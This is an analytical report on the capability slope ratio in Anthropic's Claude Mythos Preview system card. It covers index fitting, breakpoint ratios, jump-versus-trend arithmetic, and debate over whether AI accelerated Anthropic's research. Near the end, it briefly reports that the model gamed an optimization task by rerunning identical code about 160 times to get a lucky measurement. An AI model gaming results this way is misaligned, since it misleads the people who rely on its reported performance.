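# The capability slope ratio in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview system card

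## What Anthropic measured and how the index works

The capability slope ratio measures whether an AI developer's models are improving faster than they used to. It divides the recent growth rate of a capability score by the earlier growth rate. A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled. The measure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Mythos Preview, a document published with the model that reports its capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic published the card on 7 April 2026 but released the model only to partners, for defensive cybersecurity. It found slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3 and attributed the faster pace to human research.

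### A threshold about the pace of research

Anthropic tracks the pace of AI progress because its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) refers to it. The RSP is a voluntary policy that names capability thresholds and what the company does when a model reaches them. One threshold concerns the automation of AI research and development (R&D). Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems, and it wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop, before progress becomes extreme.

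Section 2.3.2 of the card restates version 3.1 of the policy, under which a model can cross the threshold in either of two ways. It crosses if it could "substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a comparable price. It also crosses if it causes "dramatic acceleration of (e.g., doubling) the pace of AI progress", provided this happens "for reasons related to the automation of AI R&D". Anthropic summarizes the acceleration test as two years of progress compressed into one.

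Anthropic wants to detect AI-attributable acceleration, the part of an increase in the pace of progress that AI systems themselves cause. A laboratory can also speed up because it hired people, bought computing power or improved its tools, and a threshold on overall pace would trigger on any of these. Anthropic does not treat a doubling of headcount, or of what each researcher gets done, as a doubling of progress, because it expects diminishing returns to research effort.

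The slope ratio, however, measures the overall pace of capability gains, whatever their causes. Anthropic therefore uses it to rule out AI-driven acceleration, reasoning that if capability has not accelerated, such acceleration is probably absent. If capability has accelerated, staff must find out whether AI was the cause and whether faster capability gains mean faster progress as the policy defines it. Ruling out acceleration this way can fail, because AI assistance could offset a slowdown elsewhere, such as in the growth of computing power, and leave the overall slope unchanged.

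Anthropic needed a new test partly because recent Claude models pass the thresholds on all but one of the automated research tasks it used in earlier system cards. It had used those tasks on the reasoning that a model that failed them could hardly be accelerating research. One of the tasks is to speed up a piece of low-level code for AI chips. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of human work, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 399-fold.

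### How the index scores a model

The capability score originated with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. No single benchmark can track a long trend, because weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to join benchmarks so that harder ones can compare models that are too strong for the easier ones.

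Their method borrows from item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that places test-takers' ability and test questions' difficulty on one scale. The whole model is one line:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right, C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The slope α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a low slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%.

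Only the scores are known at first. A fitting program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that reproduce them most closely, using least squares with a small penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The missing scores do little harm as long as enough models were tested on the same benchmarks. If models tested on both benchmarks A and B did far worse on B, then B is harder, and a new model with a score only on B can be placed on the same scale as an old one with a score only on A.

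In a hypothetical example, an easy benchmark has difficulty 1, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have a slope of 2. Rearranging the formula gives a model's capability as C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α, where s is its score on a benchmark, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the model | 95% | 27% |
| Capability this implies | 2.47 | 2.50 |
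| Capability if the score were 2 points lower or higher | 2.29 to 2.74 | 2.45 to 2.55 |

Both benchmarks give a capability estimate of about 2.5, but the estimate from the hard one is more than four times as precise because the model's score on it falls on a steeper part of the curve.

If a stronger model gets 100% on the easy benchmark and 98% on the hard one, the hard benchmark implies a capability of 4.95. A score of 96% would imply 4.59, 99.5% would imply 5.65, and at 100% the formula has no finite answer. The estimate therefore depends on a handful of questions, some of which may have wrong answer keys. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65 on their own scale, so the 0.7 difference between scoring 98% and 99.5% is large. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* makes the same point about test design, that a thousand questions of similar difficulty detect differences well near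 that difficulty and poorly elsewhere.

The index's units are arbitrary. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by the same factor, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves the predicted scores unchanged as long as the benchmarks' slopes adjust. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. These choices don't affect the slope ratio, because multiplying by a factor changes the early and late capability slopes in the same proportion, and adding a constant changes neither. This is why Epoch AI treats absolute slopes as meaningless but changes in slope as informative.

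That holds only if equal steps on the scale are equal steps in capability, and the scale depends on an assumed S-shaped curve. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same size as the step from 115 to 130. A different curve could change the spacing between the strongest models, and therefore the ratio.

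The method also differs from standard IRT, which uses the pass or fail result on each question. Ho and colleagues use the average score on a whole benchmark, because per-question results are often unavailable. As a result, they point out, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence without adding information. The choice of what to count as a benchmark therefore affects the result.

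### Anthropic's version of the index

Epoch AI publishes the code for ECI, which combines 41 benchmarks. Anthropic used this code to fit the same kind of statistical model to a table that combined Epoch's scores for other companies' models with its own internal results. A single fit would place both sets of results on a common scale of difficulty. The table holds about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic.

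Anthropic enters each configuration of a model separately, so a Claude model that writes out its reasoning before answering counts as one model and the same Claude answering directly counts as another. The fit can estimate each configuration's capability from whichever benchmarks it was run on, with wider error bars when there are few benchmarks.

Only a few models and evaluations connect the internal and external parts of the table, so Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. On 8 April, a day after publication, Anthropic renamed the score in section 2.3.6 the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, to distinguish its internal fork from Epoch's public leaderboard. The limited overlap matters less for the slope ratio, which compares Claude models with one another. It could still distort the trend if the older models' scores come mainly from public benchmarks and the newer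 models' scores from internal tests. Anthropic gives no breakdown that would show whether they do.

Outsiders can repeat the method on public scores, but they cannot recompute AECI, so they depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks, which the company names as its greatest uncertainty. Anthropic used the set it regularly tracks and acknowledges that this set is already a selection. The choice may matter for Claude in particular. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above their model's prediction on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models scored below it on GeoBench, a benchmark that relies on images. A single number averages over these differences, so a set with many coding benchmarks would put Claude models higher than one with many vision benchmarks.

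Most of the benchmarks in the table are easier than Claude Mythos Preview's level, so few of them help determine its score, and its error bars are large. The index measures this model less precisely than any other, and as the newest model it has the most influence on the recent slope.

### From scores to a slope ratio

For each Claude model, Anthropic first selects the configuration of thinking and effort settings with the highest AECI. It then keeps only the models that scored higher than every earlier one, and these form the capability frontier. If three successive models scored 140, 139 and 145, Anthropic would drop the second.

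Anthropic then chooses a breakpoint, the model at which the trend divides into an early and a late segment. It fits a two-piece line to AECI over time and divides the late slope by the early slope. If the index rose 12 points a year before the breakpoint and 24 points a year after it, the slope ratio would be 2. Anthropic repeats the calculation with each of the three models before the latest release as the breakpoint, so the late slope is determined by one to three later models, always including Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledges that there are few data points, but argues that the earlier trend was steady enough for a real departure to show.

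Anthropic then removed whole families of benchmarks, and groups of models, to see whether the ratio held up. It also went back to each past release date and refitted the entire index using only the data available at the time. This walk-forward test checks whether every new model looks like a break from the trend when it is released and falls into line later. Both checks are sensible, but Anthropic published no ratios from either. Its descriptions of the results are also in tension. Section 2.3.6 reports that the removals confirm the "relative stability" of the ratio, while section 2.3.8 reports that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to data and method.

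To produce the error bars, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and drew the range that holds 95% of the resulting scores. The bars show how much a model's AECI depends on which of the company's benchmarks are in the fit, but not how it would change with a different collection. They may also be too narrow. For a plain average, the spread across random 80% subsamples is only half the ordinary standard error unless the analyst rescales it, and Anthropic mentions no rescaling. An IRT score is not a plain average, so the factor here could differ. The bars cover only the scores of single models. Anthropic gives no interval for the ratio itself, only three values from three breakpoints.

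### Testing whether a trend bends at all

Two lines nearly always fit a noisy series better than one, and their slopes nearly always differ, so a ratio above 1 is weak evidence of acceleration unless we know how often a steady trend would produce it. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data. They used a program to search for the breakpoint and counted an acceleration as detected when the slope ratio passed a set threshold. With moderate noise, the program detected a true doubling of the slope within two to three months. But when the simulated progress was steady, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation. On real data from the whole industry, it found a break in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689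 after, a ratio of 1.95 that fell just short of their threshold of 2.

The false-alarm rate does not apply directly to Anthropic's analysis, because Anthropic sets its breakpoints by rule, may have cleaner data from its own tests, and has fewer models. Anthropic does not report a false-alarm rate of its own.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* analyzes 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. It fits two connected line segments at each of 5,000 possible breakpoints away from the edges of the period. The best fit puts the break at 8 April 2024, with progress of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85.

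They then compared this fit with a single straight line, using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Both measure how closely a model fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter, and lower values are better. The two-segment fit had an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for the single line, and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. The researchers also resampled the data 2,000 times. The two-segment fit had the lower AIC in 90% of the resampled frontiers and the lower BIC in about 80%, and the 90% interval for the slope ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1. So even with 17 frontier models and a break far from either end of the data, the estimate of the speedup was imprecise. Anthropic published neither a comparison with a single line nor an interval for its slope ratio.

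Faster progress can also be described with curves other than two straight segments. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which appeared nine days after the system card, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability across the industry. It trained each curve on the early data, scored the curve's predictions of later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which guards against a problem with any frontier built from model releases, which is that a developer can seem to progress faster just by releasing models more often.

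Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, including ECI. The best description was one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and another for all other models. But several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. If progress speeds up smoothly, there is no correct breakpoint, and the slope ratio depends on where the analyst puts one.

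## The result, and whether one model shows a lasting change

Anthropic found a slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. Claude Mythos Preview appeared to lie above the trend of the earlier Claude models, although its error bars were "quite large". Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster growth would continue with future models.

The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* lists the slopes its author took from Anthropic's chart for two of the three ratios. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the breakpoint, growth went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With Claude Opus 4.6, the last frontier model before Mythos Preview, it went from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The early slopes are almost the same, but the late slopes differ because the segment after Opus 4.5 covers more than four months and two new models, while the one after Opus 4.6 covers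 two months and only Mythos Preview.

The upper end of the range therefore depends on one score, the least precise in the index. Anthropic warned that another reasonable selection of benchmarks could emphasize or play down Mythos Preview's strengths. With Opus 4.6 as the breakpoint, each point of error in Mythos Preview's score changes the ratio by about 0.4, so a score three points too high would turn a true ratio of 3.1 into 4.3.

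### A jump or a steeper line

A slope ratio above 1 can reflect either a one-time jump or a lasting increase in the pace of progress. In a jump, one model lands above the old trend line but progress then continues at the old slope, so the developer gains only a few months. If the slope itself has increased, each later model lands further above the old line. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress compressed into one, which requires the faster pace to last for a year, so a jump worth a few months falls well short of it.

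Nine days later, on 16 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and published the figures needed to measure the jump. It conceded that the new model trailed Mythos Preview (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a single line to the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview lay about 5.8 points above that line. Opus 4.7 lay about 1.0 point above it, within the error bars of the old trend.

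With these numbers, a simple illustration shows how much of the published range a jump could produce by itself. Suppose that every model before Mythos Preview lies exactly on the old line, which rises s points a year. Mythos Preview arrives T years after the breakpoint model and lies J points above the line. The index has then risen by sT + J since the breakpoint, so the late slope is s + J/T. Dividing by s gives:

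slope ratio = 1 + (J/s)/T

With J = 5.8 and s = 13.6, J/s is 0.43 years, so Mythos Preview arrived about five months earlier than the previous trend predicted. The slope ratio depends on how long a window the analyst spreads that lead over. Anthropic (2025) introduced Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026.

| Breakpoint | Years until Mythos Preview | Ratio from one jump (illustration) | Ratio in Anthropic's chart |
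|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 2.2 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 4.28 |

So a single jump, with no change in the underlying pace, gives a ratio of 2.2 or 3.6 depending on the breakpoint.

The arithmetic also explains part of the gap between the last two columns. With Opus 4.5 as the breakpoint, the late line must also fit Opus 4.6, which in the illustration is still on the old line and so lowers the late slope. A least-squares line that starts at Opus 4.5 and includes both later models gives a ratio of 1.9, close to the published 1.86.

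The gap for Opus 4.6 has a different source. If Anthropic's two lines meet at that model, slopes of 15.7 and 67.4 put Mythos Preview 8.6 points above the old line, not 5.8. The estimated jump shrank by a third from one system card to the next. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, read off the first chart, and about 152 and 159, read off the second. The scores may have changed because Anthropic added models or benchmarks, which changes every score in the fit. Whatever the reason, the revision gives some idea of how uncertain Mythos Preview's position is.

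The third breakpoint is harder to explain by a jump alone. Its ratio must be at least 1.86, the bottom of Anthropic's range, which belongs to Opus 4.5. Under Anthropic's rule, the third breakpoint should be an older model with a longer late window. A jump above a perfectly straight line would then give it a lower ratio than Opus 4.5. Either the older models scatter around the line, which is likely with so few of them, or growth had already picked up somewhat before Mythos Preview.

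Moving the breakpoint gives a rough test of when the change happened. If growth had become steeper at Opus 4.5 and stayed that way, Opus 4.6 would already lie on the steeper line, and both breakpoints would give similar ratios. Instead, the ratio more than doubles between them, so most of the extra growth came in the last step. A jump would produce this pattern, but so would a change of slope that began in February 2026. Only one frontier model came after that point, so nobody could tell the two apart from the frontier scores available in April.

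The ratio depends on the release date as well as the score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have announced Mythos Preview at an earlier stage of development than its other models, because it planned no general release and so needed less time for testing and safeguards. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* likewise allows for another month before a full release. In the illustration, the same score a month later would cut the ratio for the Opus 4.6 breakpoint from 3.6 to 2.4.

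### What Opus 4.7 adds

Opus 4.7 was almost on the old line, but it doesn't affect the slope ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview and Anthropic's rule for the frontier therefore excludes it. The rule also excludes Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic later placed between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on AECI.

The rule makes the ratio depend on the order of releases, even if Anthropic's research is the same. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 on 7 April and Mythos Preview on 16 April, with the same scores, Opus 4.7 would have been a frontier model and the most recent breakpoint. The index would have risen about 4.5 points in nine days, and the slope ratio would have exceeded 13.

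A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that Opus 4.7 was evidence against an acceleration, because the next Opus should have been above the old trend if Mythos Preview had sped up Anthropic's research much. The author, who had written most of the post before Opus 4.7 appeared, called this a good point and addressed it in the final text. Mythos Preview probably arrived too late to contribute much to Opus 4.7, since the two were announced only nine days apart.

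Anthropic's dates support that reply. Staff had the first version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, seven weeks before the release of Opus 4.7. That left little time for it to affect Opus 4.7, which was presumably far along. Opus 4.7 therefore shows little about what Mythos Preview can do for research. It is better evidence on whether Anthropic's methods had generally improved by April, and it counts against a general speedup.

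It doesn't count for much if the two models differ greatly in size. The commenter said that a developer that starts training a larger class of model could get a one-time gain in AECI, after which the old trend would resume from the higher level. Todd notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much, which suggests that it is about five times as large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites second-hand accounts of a leak about a new tier of models above Opus, and gives an 85% probability that Mythos Preview belongs to it.

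The evidence on computing power is weaker. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that Anthropic had used around 10^27 arithmetic operations to train Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds that this roughly matches Epoch AI's long-run trend for the industry. The training run could still have been unusually large for Anthropic, but the author found no reliable estimates for its other recent models.

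Opus 4.7's score could also mislead. Developers can train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. The commenter pointed out that if Anthropic had distilled Opus 4.7 from Mythos Preview, the larger model may only have kept the Opus models on their existing trend. Without distillation, Opus 4.7 might have fallen below it.

### Outside readings in spring 2026

Todd found that two measures of Mythos Preview seemed to conflict. Epoch AI had not published an official score for the model on its public index when Todd wrote, but outsiders estimated it at about 161, which was on the trend that the industry had followed since 2024. On Anthropic's index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months.

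Todd's best guess was that the two indices contain different tests. Anthropic's probably includes more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps on its own, while progress at the top of Epoch's index depends more on mathematics. He would give more weight to Anthropic's version because he thinks agentic coding matters more for a feedback loop in AI research.

A reader of Todd's essay offered a simpler explanation. The estimate of 161 came from a chart by the writer Ramez Naam, who had converted Anthropic's AECI scores to Epoch's scale to compare Claude with models from OpenAI and Google. Both readings therefore use the same Anthropic data. If the conversion only stretches and shifts the scale, it cannot remove a bend in the Claude trend, just as the choice of units does not affect the slope ratio. The result looks less dramatic because Naam compares Mythos Preview with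 the whole industry, while Anthropic compares it only with earlier Claude models. Todd observes that Anthropic had been behind on ECI. A company that is behind can rise well above its own trend just by catching up with the industry's.

So "on trend" and "above trend" can both be right, and the industry comparison neither refutes Anthropic's result nor independently confirms where Mythos Preview stands. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* did not verify Naam's conversion, which Naam said he had done with Claude Opus, and notes that the converted score for Claude 3 Opus did not match the public one, although most of the others did. Todd had heard that 161 was probably a little too high. Epoch sets the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but Anthropic reportedly used the updated version, which would inflate the converted scores without changing the slope ratio.

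Todd concluded that it was too early to tell. One data point should barely move the best estimate of a trend, and he considered four explanations for it:

- The score is a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up.
- Anthropic increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which it cannot keep repeating.
- Models are learning general planning and error-correction skills, so that progress on long tasks will keep speeding up.
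- AI has made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they now progress three times as fast.

He thought a fluke, catching up or a large training run was most plausible. Any of these would be a one-time jump, while the last two explanations imply a lasting change.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also judges the result a likely outlier, but first works out what would follow if it were not. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. The paper estimates that the horizon for 50% success had been doubling about every three months. Dividing that by 4.28 gives a doubling time of 0.7 months. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, two months at this pace would give Mythos Preview a horizon of 87 hours. If the horizon then doubled every month, by the end of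 2026 models could complete tasks that take a person about five working years, though the author did not consider this likely.

METR's later measurements, which used different tasks from Anthropic's index, partly check these forecasts. For an early version of Mythos Preview, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval includes Todd's forecast of about 40 hours, which came from the correlation between METR's results and AECI, but not the forecast of 87 hours. METR could not be more exact because only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so its tests had too few hard tasks at the same point as Anthropic's index did.

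The horizon for 80% success is shorter, and METR has more tasks of that length. Todd had called it a key figure to watch and expected about six hours. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes, compared with 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates by eye that the 80% horizon normally doubles every three to four months. At that rate, the gain is worth four to six months of progress, and Anthropic made it in about two. This supports a real jump, though a somewhat smaller one than the AECI scores had led Todd to expect. The final version of the model may have been more capable than the one METR tested.

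Only later models could show whether the faster pace would last, and Todd proposed watching the next one or two big releases. In the illustration, a frontier model back on the old line would score about 1 point above Mythos Preview six months later. If Anthropic kept its lead but returned to the old pace, the difference would be about 7 points. If growth had become 1.86 times as fast, it would be about 13 points. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 with a score of 162.1, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, called it the first Opus on the Mythos trend line.

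## Anthropic's four reasons for not crediting AI

Anthropic accepted that its capability trend had bent upward with Claude Mythos Preview, and that it could not tell why from the slope alone. It gave four reasons, which it called independent, for concluding that AI assistance had not doubled the pace of progress. They are based on interviews with researchers, the timing of the measurement, an estimate of how productivity affects progress, and a check of early claims about what the model had contributed.

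### Interviews with the researchers

Anthropic traces the gains it can identify to specific research advances. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made those advances without significant help from the AI models of the time, which were less capable than Mythos Preview. If these human-made advances produced the bend, then AI did not cause it.

This reason covers only the gains that Anthropic could identify, and the company doesn't estimate how much of the bend they account for. Interviews about a few advances could also miss small amounts of AI help throughout the work. For example, a researcher might have had the decisive idea unaided but tested it weeks earlier because Claude wrote the experiment's code. The researcher could truthfully call the advance human, even though AI sped it up.

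Anthropic calls the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the research details are sensitive. It says external reviewers received more detail and refers readers to section 2.3.7. But that section only describes how METR, Epoch AI and other partners tested the model. It does not identify these reviewers or report what they saw and whether they agreed.

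In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz likewise treats the human origin of the gains as an assurance from Anthropic, and he attributes the bend to the model's larger size. That explanation does not depend on the interviews, but it leaves open how much AI helped make the larger model possible.

### The timing of the measurement

The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any AI help must have come from earlier models. The threshold, however, concerns what Mythos Preview itself can do. Anthropic concludes that even if AI had caused the bend, an earlier model would have been responsible, not the one being assessed.

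In a footnote to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt objects that this "seems backward". If weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger model should speed it up even more. He considers this a minor or moderate flaw in the card.

Greenblatt is right about the inference. If earlier models had doubled the pace, Anthropic would have reached its threshold before Mythos Preview existed, and a better model would hardly bring the company back below it. The timing argument therefore works only if the interviews rule out a large contribution from earlier models, so the two reasons are not independent. The timing alone shows only that the slope contains no information about Mythos Preview's own help.

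That postpones the question. Mowshowitz expected any such effect to show up only after another few months, and Anthropic describes trend analysis as "highly noisy and backward-looking". The company wants its threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, but trend analysis can't provide this evidence until the next models are built. To judge the model's current effect, Anthropic had to rely on its staff's reports.

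### From productivity to progress

Anthropic surveyed technical staff about their productivity uplift, which is how many times as much they get done with Mythos Preview as with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4×. But progress also depends on compute, because researchers have to test promising ideas at large scale. Using its own estimate of how strongly progress responds to researcher output, Anthropic concludes that the overall multiplier on progress is below 2×, and that reaching 2× would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed.

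Anthropic doesn't publish the estimate, but its figures allow a reconstruction. Suppose that progress equals uplift raised to a fixed power p, and that 40× uplift gives 2× progress:

40^p = 2, so p = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

progress at 4× uplift = 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

"Roughly an order of magnitude" is imprecise, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact figure. If 2× progress required a 20× uplift, a 4× uplift would give 1.4× progress, and if it required an 80× uplift, a 4× uplift would give 1.2×.

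The assumption of a fixed power matters more, because it means that every doubling of uplift speeds up progress by the same percentage, about 14%, however scarce compute becomes. If compute is a real bottleneck, the first doublings should help a lot and the later ones very little. Suppose instead that 51% of a project's time depends on how fast staff work, and the other 49% is spent waiting for experiments, which AI cannot shorten. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.49 + 0.51/uplift). This formula also gives about 2× at 40× uplift, but it gives 1.6× at 4×, and no amount of uplift would push progress much beyond 2×.

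Both versions keep Anthropic below its threshold because they assume that 2× progress takes 40× uplift. On that assumption, 4× uplift must give less than 2× progress, whatever the shape of the curve. The argument therefore depends on the 40× figure, and Greenblatt is very sceptical of it. In his model, the speed of algorithmic progress is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour is how much faster staff work. With compute unchanged, 4× labour gives about 2.15× algorithmic progress. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect, so overall progress rises to about 1.75× its original speed. He would expect 2× overall progress to take an uplift of about 5.3×, and understands that the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would put the required uplift at around 8×.

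Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds values for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the results for both ends of that range alongside the two reconstructions.

| Model | Progress at 4× uplift | Uplift needed for 2× progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed power, fitted to Anthropic's figures | 1.3× | 40× |
| Compute bottleneck, fitted to Anthropic's figures | 1.6× | 40× |
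| Greenblatt's model, labour exponent 0.3 | 1.3× | 21× |
| Greenblatt's model, labour exponent 0.55 | 1.75× | 5.3× |
| Greenblatt's model, labour exponent 0.7 | 2.1× | 3.7× |

Even the lowest exponent requires only about half the uplift that Anthropic's figures imply, and the highest requires no more than the reported 4×. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, because Greenblatt excludes diminishing returns to research effort, while Anthropic includes them.

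Greenblatt nevertheless doubts that Anthropic was close to a doubling, because he doubts the 4× figure. Taken literally, that figure would mean AI helped the company as much as if every employee thought, wrote, coded and held meetings four times as fast. His own low-confidence guess was 1.55×, which his formula converts to about 1.2× progress. Staff may have answered a different question, such as how much longer their current tasks would take without AI. That would give a higher number, because people use AI for low-value work they would otherwise skip. Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had published neither the survey question nor how much it believed the answers. Anthropic later included an extended survey about Mythos Preview in the Opus 4.7 system card, as Mowshowitz notes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

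Uplift can be estimated from the company's code output, without asking staff how productive they feel. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR used this figure to estimate uplift in a note that gives his own opinion. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI has sped up nothing else. A standard production function from economics then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8×. The estimate barely changes with how easily code can substitute for other research work.

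Kwa's range depends on the quality of the code. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the range falls to 2.3–2.7×. If the new code is also 1.83 times as wordy, a figure he calls sketchy, it falls to 1.8–2.1×. Researchers may also be writing code that is barely useful, or because it has become fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5×, which is well below 4×, but his threshold is also lower. He applies Greenblatt's exponents to research alone, leaving out the growth of training runs, and finds that 2.8× uplift gives 1.77× progress and that 3.5× would give 2×.

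Kwa's figures also provide a rough check on the interviews. In the last quarter of 2025, shortly before staff had Mythos Preview, code output per person was 2.5 times the earlier level. The same formulas give an uplift of about 1.6× and research progress of about 1.3×. This supports Anthropic's claim that earlier models had not doubled the pace, although it ignores any help with work other than coding. Output then rose to 5.8 times the earlier level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that, so the check is much less reassuring about the period when staff were using Mythos Preview.

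### Early claims that shrank

In the first weeks of internal use, some people claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made a major contribution to research. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, it became less clear who deserved the credit once Anthropic had looked at the full timeline. Anthropic presents these cases as examples of the gap between getting more done and making measurably faster progress.

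Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias because it focused on positive claims. Checking those claims can correct exaggerations, but it won't find contributions that nobody noticed. The company doesn't say how many claims there were or how large the contributions were after checking. Reliable execution could also add up to a large acceleration even if the model made no discoveries.

External testing of an early version gives some idea of the model's research ability. Testers gave it an unpublished machine learning task that depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to come up with, test and implement those four. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it ran out of time, and partly because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses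 too little and drew overconfident conclusions. More time might have improved the result, but the task also had quick, clear feedback, which much AI research lacks.

### The verdict and its critics

Anthropic concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that Mythos Preview does not cross the threshold for automated AI research. Its main reason was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgment, and Anthropic concedes that its basis is hard to show to others. One of its examples is an optimization task in which the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

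In a separate survey, one of 18 staff thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but did not do so this time.

Most of this evidence concerns replacing researchers, but a model can also cross the threshold by accelerating progress. Anthropic considers dramatic acceleration without replacement unlikely. It argues that because so much talent and compute already goes into improving its models, doubling the pace of progress would require either abilities broad enough to replace many senior staff or extreme specialized skills, which staff would notice.

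In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was probably right, but he was less confident than he would have liked. Anthropic's method calls for further investigation if capability accelerates, and he wrote, "Dare I say that acceleration has been detected." He found 4× uplift striking in itself and questioned a standard that would prompt so little concern until uplift reached 40×. He also pointed out that the relevant comparison for the survey was with junior rather than senior staff. He thought the answers were consistent with Mythos Preview being unable to replace an entry-level researcher, but did not rule out that it could.

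In May 2026, METR raised similar problems with Anthropic's February 2026 report, which covers models up to Opus 4.6. METR states that its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* does not apply to Mythos Preview. The February report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The lowest probability they could choose for the model replacing an entry-level researcher within three months was "<50%", which could mean anything from 0% to 49%. The survey referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged low answers. Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. One of them never directly answered the question, and in its original review METR faulted Anthropic for counting that person as a no.

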